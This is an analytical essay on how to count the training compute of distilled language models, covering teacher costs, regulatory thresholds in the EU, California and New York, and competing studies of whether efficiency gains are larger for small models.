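| Logits, plus a share of the teacher's training by use | 3.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.0 |
| Logits, plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 9.1 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 10.5 |
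| Logits, plus all of the teacher's training | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 70 |

None of these totals is wrong, because they measure different things. If the logits are already on disk, the extra compute needed for one more student is the student-only figure. If the developer has the teacher but still has to run it, the extra compute also includes producing the logits. A company deciding whether to add another size to its range of models should use one of these two figures, since the teacher's training compute is the same whatever the company decides.

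Counting all of the teacher's training gives the compute needed to start from nothing, which is the right figure for a developer who has no teacher and wants to know what it would take to repeat the whole process. The two rules that split the teacher's training give an average figure, with the advantage that all the users' shares add up to the compute the developer actually used.

If only the compute for producing the teacher's logits is counted, distillation multiplies the student's training compute by $1 + N_T/(3N_S)$, where $N_T$ and $N_S$ are the parameter counts of the teacher and student. The multiplier here is 3.9 however long the student trains, because each extra token adds student and teacher compute in the same proportion. The compute used to train the teacher is fixed, so its ratio to the student's compute falls from 66 at 2 trillion tokens to 33 at 4 trillion, and overtraining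 a distilled student makes its teacher look less important.

### Storing the logits

If all ten students train on the same text, the teacher needs to process it only once, and each student's share of the compute for generating logits falls to $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The marginal total then drops from 3.9 to 1.3 times student-only compute, or from 10.5 to 7.9 times if a tenth of the teacher's training is included. The compute needed to produce a single student starting from nothing doesn't change, because the teacher still has to process all 2 trillion tokens.

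Reusing the teacher's outputs takes disk space instead of more compute. Keeping 256 values per token, as Google did for Gemma 3, would take about 3 petabytes if each value and its token ID together fill six bytes. The students must also share a vocabulary and train on the same documents. On-policy distillation rules out reuse because the teacher has to score each student's own answers.

Training the teacher and student at the same time, called codistillation, can also save the extra pass, because the logits come from forward passes that the teacher's training needs anyway. Somala, Ho and Krier note in their essay for Epoch AI that Meta codistilled Llama 4 Maverick with its larger Behemoth model. The student's compute total could then include none of the compute for these shared passes, or half of it. Either choice is defensible, and the difference is at most a few times the student's own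 compute.

### Average cost changes after the training is over

Amortisation spreads the compute used to train the teacher over its students and its other uses. Equal shares are a problem because each student's total then depends on how many other students the teacher has. If the developer in the example trains ninety more students, the total for each of the first ten falls from 10.5 to 4.6 times student-only compute, although nothing about those students has changed. The developer could make any student appear to need little compute by training many others, useful or not.

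Equal shares also add disproportionately to small students' compute totals. A student with one billion parameters and the same 2 trillion tokens would take only $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train but would be assigned the same tenth of the teacher's training compute. Its total, including the compute for logits, would be 77 times its student-only compute. Dividing the teacher's training compute in proportion to each student's own compute would avoid this.

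Splitting by use is closer to how a company would account for a machine that serves several product lines. The example assigns each student one sixtieth of the teacher's training compute, because each student accounts for 2 trillion of the 120 trillion tokens that the teacher processes over its life. But nobody knows that lifetime total in advance. If customers had used only 10 trillion tokens when the student was finished, the student's total compute would be 8.3 times its student-only compute. The ratio would fall to 5.0 after 100 trillion customer tokens and towards 3.9 if the teacher stayed in service for long enough. A developer could instead use a forecast, as companies do when they write off equipment, but an outsider could not check it.

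It isn't obvious that a token the teacher generates for a customer should count the same as one it scores for a student. Generating text uses chips much less efficiently than scoring it, so dividing the teacher's compute by chip time would assign even less of it to the students than dividing it by token count.

Average compute per student is the least useful of the three measures for comparing training methods. Whether distillation beats ordinary training depends on the marginal compute for the next student and on the full compute for a newcomer. The average is mainly useful for bookkeeping, such as checking a company's reported training runs against the chips it owns.

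### Families and chains of teachers

Full charges should never be added together, because each one includes the teacher's training. In the example, the ten students' totals for starting from nothing add up to $6.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and listing the teacher separately raises the sum to $7.3 \times 10^{25}$. That sum counts the teacher's training eleven times and is about seven times the $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP the developer used.

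A teacher may itself have been distilled from a larger model. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model learned from one with 400 billion parameters, also trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the largest model takes $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and computing its logits for the middle model takes another $1.2 \times 10^{25}$. Counting the training and logits of both teachers, producing the 8-billion-parameter student takes $5.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, or 570 times the compute used to train the student alone.

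The chain matters much less if each student is assigned a tenth of its teacher's total compute. The middle model's total then includes a tenth of the largest model's training compute, and each small student's total includes a tenth of the middle model's total. This makes a small student's total 27 times its student-only compute. That total includes only a hundredth of the largest model's training compute, and one more link in the chain would reduce the share to a thousandth.

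Counting a teacher's full compute toward each student leaves no natural place to stop. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write and clean training text for Qwen3, and those models may have learned from others. Public web pages also contain text written by models, so a strict count for almost any new model would include compute from almost every older one. A workable rule needs a cutoff, such as counting only the models that the developer deliberately used as teachers.

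The total compute of all the runs that led to a student can also overstate what a new developer would need to reproduce it. The developer would not have to repeat every run, and might use a smaller teacher or skip one of the teachers. The total is therefore an upper limit on the minimum compute needed.

### Open-weight, paid and undisclosed teachers

If someone else trained the 70-billion-parameter teacher and released its parameters, the student's developer uses $3.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, including the compute for the logits. That is the correct marginal compute for anyone who can download the teacher, but it doesn't show how much the student would have needed if nobody had trained the teacher. Anyone estimating how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls has to specify which situation they are describing, because the release of one strong open-weight model can suddenly reduce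 the compute needed for many students without anyone improving a training method.

A developer who uses a teacher through a paid service usually receives text instead of logits and has to estimate the compute used to generate it. Suppose the developer in the example buys 400 billion tokens of text and trains the student on each token five times. A 70-billion-parameter teacher needs $5.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to generate this text, which raises the student's total to 1.6 times student-only compute. Generating the text takes much less compute than providing logits because the teacher processes a fifth as many tokens.

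The API price gives only a rough check on the compute used to generate the text. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, the text costs 400,000 dollars. That would rent an Nvidia H100 chip for 200,000 hours at two dollars an hour, enough for about $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP at half the chip's maximum speed, or six times the true figure. But the price also has to cover profit, the teacher's training, and chips that run far below full speed while generating text. In that sense, an API price already splits the cost of the teacher's training by use, but in dollars and on terms that only the seller knows.

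Somala, Ho and Krier estimate that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o used compute equal to about 25 percent of phi-4's pre-training compute budget. Counting that compute would multiply phi-4's training total by 1.25, or by 1.33 if the budget already includes it. They call phi-4 a relatively extreme example, so the correction is probably modest for most models trained on synthetic text. These figures leave out the compute used to train GPT-4o, which is much larger, though OpenAI has not disclosed the amount.

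Discarded text can change this. If the teacher in the example wrote ten answers for every one the developer kept, generation compute would rise to $5.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and the student's total to 6.8 times student-only compute. Heavy filtering is common for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

When a developer doesn't disclose the teacher, outsiders can only give a range for total compute. If the teacher of Gemma 3 4B used 27 billion parameters per token, producing the logits for every training token would bring the total to 3.3 times the compute used to train the student alone. With 400 billion parameters per token, the total would be 35 times as much as for the student alone.

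### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1, a model trained to reason, a month later. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, largely with reinforcement learning, and it used reasoning examples from an R1 model in V3's post-training. A rule that adds all of a teacher's compute to its student's total would be circular here, because each model's total would include the other's.

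Counting each training run once avoids the circular dependence between V3 and R1. V3's pre-training came first, then the reinforcement learning that produced an R1 model, then V3's post-training on examples from that model. Somala, Ho and Krier estimate that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early version of R1, took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. If pre-training took 100 units, reinforcement learning took about 20, and the finished V3 required about 120 plus some smaller steps. Adding R1's full 120 units to the 100 for V3's pre-training would give about 220, because the pre-training would be counted twice.

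In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) use DeepSeek's V3 as their main example of misleading accounting. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. Casper et al. object that this figure left out the training of R1, which they describe as a more powerful teacher, and conclude that the actual costs were much greater.

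They are right about the omission, but it doesn't support such a strong conclusion. R1 was built from V3's own base model, so the 6 million dollar figure already included most of the compute used to make the teacher. If the missing reinforcement learning took a fifth of the pre-training compute, including it would raise the figure to about 7 million. This is approximate, because the R1 model that taught V3 may not have used the same amount of compute as R1-Zero. Their claim that V3's development "heavily" featured distillation also needs qualifying, since the R1 examples were used only after pre-training.

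DeepSeek acknowledged that its $6 million figure for V3 excluded earlier research and experiments, which is a better reason to think the model cost far more. A model trained without a teacher would have those costs too, so they aren't due to distillation.

### The rules that databases and researchers use

Many estimates of trends in AI use Epoch AI's database, which adds a model's pre-training and post-training compute and leaves out other uses, such as generating synthetic data. Under this rule, the example student's total is $9.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and Phi-4's entry would leave out the compute used for GPT-4o. The rule is practical because outsiders can often find a model's parameter and token counts but rarely its teacher's. However, compute moved from student to teacher looks like compute saved in trends estimated from such data.

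Casper and colleagues want developers to count all the compute they use for a project, including teacher training, discarded attempts and queries bought from other companies. Developers could estimate the compute behind a bought query when they can't know it. They argue that any exemption gives developers somewhere to hide compute, and they criticise a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on these grounds. As they describe it, the brief would count only end-to-end training and exclude discarded branches, so it would apparently leave out a separately trained teacher.

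They do exempt resources that other people have released openly. It is often impossible to find out how much compute went into these, and because anyone can use them, such resources set a baseline for what every developer can do. They suggest that regulators might still count a resource if the same developer released it within, for example, six months before starting the new model. Otherwise, a company could publish its teacher one week and distil it the next without having to count the teacher's compute.

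In the example, a student of the developer's own teacher would count as $6.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and an identical student of someone else's open teacher would count as $3.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The rule makes sense as a measure of what the developer contributed, but it fails as a measure of what the student can do because it gives identical students different counts.

Casper and colleagues don't say how to divide a teacher's compute among ten students. They suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or whole model families instead of single models, which would make the division unnecessary. They also propose that developers file an itemised report. For research, this would be more useful than any single total, because readers could calculate whichever total they needed from the number of students and the compute used for the student, the logits and the teacher's training.

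### What the laws count

Several laws use training compute to determine which models need extra scrutiny. The table shows how each law would apply to the 8-billion-parameter student if its developer had also trained the teacher and kept everything private.

| Rule | Teacher's training | Teacher's logits or synthetic text | Count for the student (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's database | Left out | Left out | 9.6 × 10²² |
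| Frontier Model Forum brief, as its critics describe it | Apparently left out | Apparently left out | 9.6 × 10²² |
| Casper and colleagues | Included | Included | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |
| European Commission, test for systemic risk | Left out, unless the student inherits parameters | Synthetic text included, logits probably | 3.8 × 10²³ |
| California's SB 53 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 9.6 × 10²² on a literal reading |
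| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 9.6 × 10²² on a literal reading |

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. The model's provider must then evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which compute counts toward that total. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

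Under the guidelines, providers should generally include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If they train on private synthetic data, they must include the forward passes that produced it, even for discarded samples, so a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because a provider may be unable to tell that data from other public text. The compute used to train a parent model for distillation doesn't count either.

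The guidelines do not mention logits, but the general rule seems to cover them because, like private synthetic text, they come from the teacher's forward passes and improve the student. The exemption for parent models covers only their training. On this reading, the Commission's method counts roughly the extra compute that someone who already has the teacher would need to produce the student.

The guidelines count more compute for a student that starts as a cut-down copy of its teacher, because they add the compute that trained any existing parameters a provider builds on. If the developer in the example pruned the 70-billion-parameter model instead of starting from random parameters, the student's count would rise from $3.8 \times 10^{23}$ to $6.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A student pruned from Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, which took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, would exceed the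 systemic-risk threshold however small it was, while a student trained from random parameters with the same teacher could stay well below it. The count therefore depends on where the student's parameters came from, which has no fixed relation to how capable the student is. The guidelines also don't specify whether a student that keeps a tenth of the teacher's parameters must count all of the teacher's compute or only part.

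The Commission has a second threshold, $10^{23}$ FLOP, above which it presumes that a model able to generate text is general-purpose. For models without systemic risk, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The example student's own run used $9.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, just under the threshold. Adding the teacher's forward passes would put the student well over, but the wording leaves unclear whether they contribute directly to the updates. The threshold is only indicative, so a model below it can still qualify as general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile.

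One law-firm commentary, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), reads the guidelines more strictly. On its reading, a distilled variant counts as general-purpose if the larger model behind it did, because the total includes the original model's compute. Some of the guidelines' text supports this, since the Commission treats anything a provider develops downstream of a large pre-training run as the same model, and cites distillation as one reason it is hard to tell where a model ends.

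But the annex specifically exempts the training of a distillation parent, and the stricter reading would leave that exemption with little effect when both models come from the same provider. A student trained from random parameters on trillions of tokens also has its own large pre-training run. The annex is therefore probably the better guide for such students, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

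In the example, how the teacher's compute is divided could determine whether the law's strictest duties apply. Neither the teacher nor any student comes near the threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP if only its own training and logits are counted. If the ten students were all later stages of the teacher, the family would be one model with a total of $1.006 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, just over the threshold. The guidelines accept estimates within 30 percent, so a provider could report that total as above or below the threshold.

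#### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. The definition doesn't mention teachers or synthetic data. It lists what the count "shall include" without saying the list is complete, so a regulator could argue for including the compute spent on them, but a developer reading the text literally would leave it out.

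Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, warns that a company could escape California's law by training a large teacher and distilling it into a small model with frontier capabilities. He suggests that the state may need to count the teacher's compute. The loophole is real but narrower than he implies, because the company that trained the teacher is still a frontier developer. If its yearly revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and report on catastrophic risks from using the teacher internally.

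The company escapes the duties tied to the student. It wouldn't have to publish a transparency report when releasing the student, and the law encourages but doesn't require reports of serious incidents involving models below the threshold. If a different company distils the teacher, it may have no duties at all, since it may never have trained a frontier model.

Curl raises a similar problem with open-weight models. If a company fine-tunes one, the original training run seems to count toward the company's compute, even though someone else paid for it. A business such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models, could in principle become a frontier developer by adapting a large enough model for customer service. Curl objects that the developer may be unable to find out how much compute the original run took. This matters less when the model's maker publishes the number of parameters ($N$)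 and training tokens ($D$), as Alibaba did for Qwen3-8B, because $6ND$ then gives a fair estimate.

New York's original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, would have made it unnecessary to divide a teacher's compute among its students. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the developer had spent at least 5 million dollars on distilling it.

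The clause would still not have covered most small models. At two dollars an hour for an H100 running at half speed, training the 8-billion-parameter student costs about $110,000, or about $420,000 including the teacher's run to produce logits. If every number in the example were thirty times larger, so that the teacher passed $10^{26}$ operations, the student's own run would cost $3.2 million, or $12.7 million with logits. Whether the law applied to the developer would then depend on whether running the teacher counted as part of the cost of distillation.

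A 2026 amendment removed New York's distillation rule before it took effect, along with a separate 100-million-dollar threshold for the cost of a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies from January 2027 and copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. California's SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), so more states may adopt laws that don't mention teachers.

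Counting all of the teacher's compute would not fix the underlying problem that these laws use compute as a stand-in for capability. In the Apple experiments, equally good teachers produced equally good students, whether or not the teacher was overtrained. The student of an overtrained teacher would therefore have a much larger compute total without being more capable. For a law concerned with dangerous abilities, New York's original idea of covering any student of a covered teacher was better than adding up FLOP, provided that the law also tested what the student could do.

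California has an early chance to revisit the question. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The department can only advise, though Curl writes as if it could change the definition itself. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Counting only the student's compute does well on all three criteria, while adding a share of the teacher's does badly, particularly if the teacher belongs to another company or is secret.

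## Are efficiency gains really larger for small models than for large ones?

Two papers that share an author seem to give opposite answers. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 released models and concluded that better technology matters most below the frontier, where the compute needed to reach a modest test score fell 50-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained old and new kinds of network and concluded that most past gains depend on large amounts of compute, so small training runs have improved far less than people assumed.

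The results conflict less than they seem to. The 50-fold fall ends with a distilled model, and the count for that model leaves out its teacher. The advantage of large runs comes mainly from a change in network design that most developers had adopted years before the first of the 809 models came out. Neither paper shows that small models in general have gained more.

### The regression behind the 50-fold fall

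Mertens and colleagues collected models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten possible answers per question, and rescaled them so that random guessing scores zero. For model $i$, from developer $j$ in period $t$, they fitted

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i.$$

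Here $y_i$ is the rescaled score and $c_i$ is training compute, estimated as $6ND$. The term $\delta_t$ is the gain that all developers shared by period $t$, $\nu_j$ is a developer's lasting advantage, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains for the particular model. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which rises by 0.789 for every tenfold increase in compute. Dividing any other term by 0.789 therefore turns it into a compute multiplier:

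$$M = 10^{\delta_t/\beta_c}.$$

The shared gain by the last period was 0.692, which makes the multiplier 7.5.

At the frontier, the best score rose from 30.2 percent for Llama 2 70B to 84.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute grew about 5,000-fold, which alone would have added 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3, but GPT-4.5 fell 1.3 short of what its compute, date and developer would predict. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance.

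The smallest training run by a major developer that scored at least 15 percent fell from $10^{23.1}$ FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2, the first model in the series, to $10^{21.4}$ FLOP for the last.

Both findings would appear even if better methods helped models of every size equally. If all developers' methods improved 7.5-fold, the compute needed for a fixed score would fall 7.5-fold. At the frontier, where compute budgets also grew 5,000-fold, the same improvement would account for only 19 percent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. The regression assumes a uniform gain, because it applies the same multiplier to every model in a period.

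Mertens and colleagues tested whether developers of smaller models are more efficient. Developers whose models were ten times larger had compute multipliers 6.6 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Their other estimates suggest larger gains for larger runs. They split the 122 models from major developers into two halves by training compute and fitted each half separately. Putting those coefficients through their formula gives a shared gain of 1.7-fold for the small runs and 51-fold for the large ones. Both figures are very uncertain. Even if the slope is exactly right, the two-standard-error range is about 0.2 to 12 for the small runs and about 4 to 700 for the large ones. In another check, the effect of compute on scores grew over time, which would also mean larger gains for larger runs, but the growth was again not significant.

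The figure of 51 also depends on the large models' unusually flat slope of 0.467, and errors in compute estimates tend to flatten a slope. At least one estimate is about 18 times too high. The paper lists DeepSeek-V3 at $10^{25.8}$ FLOP, which matches $6ND$ for all 671 billion of its parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters per token, so its training took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

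That error also weakens the claim about the frontier. Outsiders don't know how much compute GPT-4.5 took, so Mertens and colleagues relied on a website's estimate. When they dropped such estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the best remaining model. With the corrected count, V3 used only four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, and at the fitted slope that difference explains about a quarter of the improvement between them. The slope would change if someone recounted every mixture-of-experts model, so the share that compute explains is unclear. Still, the estimate of 80 to 90 percent is less secure than it looks.

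### What a developer's advantage contains

The 50-fold fall ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Like Minitron 8B, it is a cut-down copy of Nemotron-4 15B that Muralidharan and colleagues retrained on 94 billion tokens. Its $6ND$ compute count covers only that retraining. The table compares Minitron 4B with Flan-UL2 under other ways of counting compute.

| Compute counted for Minitron 4B | Total (FLOP) | Compared with Flan-UL2 |
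|---|---|---|
| Its own retraining | 2.4 × 10²¹ | About 50 times less |
| Plus the teacher's logits | 5.3 × 10²¹ | 24 times less |
| Plus the logits and a sixth of the teacher's training | 1.3 × 10²³ | About the same |
| Plus the logits and all of the teacher's training | 7.5 × 10²³ | 6 times more |

The saving is real for someone who already has Nemotron-4 15B. Someone starting from nothing would need more compute than Google used for Flan-UL2, but would also end up with a 15-billion-parameter model much better than either.

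In the regression, shared progress accounts for a factor of 7.5 in the saving, and Nvidia's advantage over Google accounts for a factor of about 10. Mertens and colleagues call such advantages a developer's "secret sauce" and list teacher models, good datasets, fine-tuning and engineering as possible sources. They don't separate these sources, so the regression can't show how much of Nvidia's advantage comes from skill and how much from the uncounted compute of a larger model.

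The same problem affects much of the sample. Only 211 base models account for 770 of the entries, and the researchers generally gave each variant the token count of its base model. Fine-tuning on text from a stronger model can raise a variant's score with little or no change in its compute.

Microsoft's estimated multiplier is 60.5, practically the same as Nvidia's. These multipliers are relative to a group of small developers, so they are larger than the differences among large companies. By the same coefficients, Microsoft was about 10 times as efficient as Google and 13 times as efficient as Meta.

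Microsoft's best-known small models, the Phi series, relied heavily on teacher models. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that phi-1.5's dataset had about 27 billion tokens, of which about 21 billion were synthetic. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) says that earlier Phi models "largely distill" the abilities of GPT-4. Phi-4 also trained on synthetic data but beat GPT-4 on science and mathematics questions, so its developers must have added something beyond copying, such as better data selection or post-training.

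Counting the compute used to write the synthetic text would not remove Microsoft's advantage. For phi-4, Epoch AI's estimate suggests a correction of at most a factor of 1.33. If that correction applied to all of Microsoft's models, the multiplier would fall from 60.5 to about 45. Counting the compute used to train GPT-4 as well could remove the whole advantage, depending on how many models that compute is divided among. Microsoft's result is therefore good evidence that a developer with access to GPT-4 could train strong small models with little compute, but not that it could have done so without GPT-4.

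### Experiments without teachers

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimate by Ho's team that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They started with a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, which transforms the signals inside the network, cut compute by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of representing word order cut it by a factor of 1.44, and replacing an older optimiser with AdamW cut it by a factor of 1.67. The gains also overlapped. Four changes made since the first transformers would have cut compute by a factor of 3.55 if their separate effects had multiplied, but together they cut it by a factor of only 1.33.

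The team then compared transformers with LSTMs, the earlier networks that read text one token at a time. They trained both on web text at a range of sizes and fitted

$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Let $f(C)$ be the transformer's compute multiplier, so that it needs only $C/f(C)$ to match an LSTM trained with $C$. Setting the two losses equal gives

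$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-0.067/0.093} = C^{0.28}.$$

Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. An early transformer scaled almost as well as a modern one, so the later changes gave roughly the same benefit at every size tested.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, the switch from Kaplan's advice to the Chinchilla rule 3.7, and everything else 2.6. At the smallest scales, they measured a gain of only 7.9-fold. Adding other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenizers raises this to about 76-fold.

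Earlier work pointed in the same direction. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reported that three changes that work at any scale together gave a 3.5-fold efficiency gain in a model with 165 million parameters. Josephson's team estimated from the literature that the transformer gave a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. One of the three changes, FlashAttention, makes attention faster on real chips without reducing the number of operations, so part of the 3.5-fold gain may not be a saving in FLOP.

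### How far can the curves be extended?

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and training it on 40 tokens per parameter took about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. The fits use only points above $10^{16}$ FLOP, so the team measured the slopes over a roughly 20-fold range of compute and extrapolated them by another factor of 65,000. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI about an earlier version that extrapolated to $10^{23}$ FLOP, calls that extrapolation heroic and adds that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale.

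Small errors in the slopes can change the total greatly over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The statistical error of each fit is tiny, but researchers have spent years learning to tune transformers at scale and little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM tuning could narrow the gap. The version that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026 gave a central estimate of 6,930-fold for the same period, about twice the current figure.

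The transformer's advantage grew within the range the team tested, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. But *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compared several optimisers with AdamW and found that some lost part of their advantage as models grew, while others gained, reaching compute savings of about 40 percent. For mixture-of-experts models, Gundlach's team assumed a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other papers that found gains of 7-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 20-fold at $10^{20}$, both growing with compute. If those findings are right, the team's study understates how much large runs have gained.

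### Small models are not always small runs

Gundlach and colleagues write that progress "for small models" has been slower than assumed, but their experiments are about small amounts of training compute. Llama 3 8B is a small model by today's standards, but training it took $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, over fifty times the compute at which they calculated the full 3,360-fold gain. Even Minitron 4B's short retraining took about 12,000 times as much compute as the largest run in their experiments. An overtrained small model can benefit from most of the improvements that favour large runs, except the Chinchilla rule, which the model's developer has deliberately set aside.

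The two papers also cover different changes. Almost every model in Mertens's sample is a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain differences among them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers seems to become more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant.

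An experiment by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, helps connect the two results. They took public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. They measured benchmark scores, as Mertens's team did, but trained every model themselves without a teacher, as Gundlach's team did.

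At $10^{19}$ FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain over the six years, less than the 44-fold product of the two. The table lists this with the other estimates for small runs.

| | Gundlach and colleagues | Patel and Han | Mertens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2012–2023 | 2019–2025 | 2022–2025 |
| Measure | Loss on web text | Ten fairly easy benchmarks | MMLU-Pro |
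| Training data | Held fixed | Improves over time | Improves over time |
| Teachers | None | None | Present but not counted |
| Gain for small runs | 7.9-fold, or about 76-fold with estimates from other papers | 15-fold | 50-fold |

Of the gains the three teams measured themselves, the largest includes teacher models whose compute wasn't counted, even though it covers the shortest period. This fits the calculation for Minitron 4B but isn't proof, because the measurements also differ in their benchmarks and amounts of compute.

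The small model *nanochat* offers a rougher check. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, but cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold fall in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) guesses that better data contributed a factor of 8 and better learning methods a factor of 5, and attributes the rest to cheaper hardware and engineering. Together, better data and learning methods would then have cut compute about 40-fold, again over a much longer period than Mertens's 50-fold saving.

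### Better data may favour small models

Data filtering is one improvement, apart from distillation, for which controlled experiments show larger gains at small scale. Most developers discard web pages that seem poor before training. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. They then trained models of several sizes on each version for as long as further training helped.

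A 15-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text still did worse than models of the same size trained on four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens, including many repeats. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave the best results. Larger models seem able to learn something from bad pages without losing much of what they learn from good ones. Filtering also hurts them more, because it leaves less text and forces more repetition.

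Large models today probably still benefit from some filtering. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the unfiltered version of a 240-trillion-token collection would become the best choice only at around $10^{30}$ FLOP, about 250 times the estimated compute of GPT-4.5. But their result suggests that a filtering gain measured in a small model will shrink in a larger one. Patel and Han say the same about their 12-fold gain from data.

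Whether efficiency gains are larger for small models depends on the improvement. The transformer helped large training runs more, while data filtering helps small ones more. Distillation mainly helps models smaller than the best one available, because it needs a good teacher model.

### Cheap experiments and familiar tests

Mertens and colleagues suggest that small models might also improve faster because developers can afford to experiment with them. Retraining Minitron 4B would take about 1,300 hours on one H100 chip at half speed, or $2,600 at two dollars an hour. A developer could try many variations and release only the best. There is a lot of variation to exploit. Among models from the major developers, those at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date and developer.

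If small models gained more mainly because experiments on them take little compute, they should also have made large gains in loss. Gundlach's team found a gain of less than tenfold, which counts against this explanation. But they tested only methods that became popular, and developers may have kept those that suited their growing budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers with a fixed amount of compute might instead find methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

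Training aimed at benchmarks probably explains part of the gap between loss and test scores. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on difficult mathematics problems, the shared gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the spread between individual models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They think this is because some developers targeted mathematics. In Patel and Han's experiment, training on a dataset rich in scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code gave worse results than training on an older collection of ordinary web pages, probably because the benchmarks tested general English.

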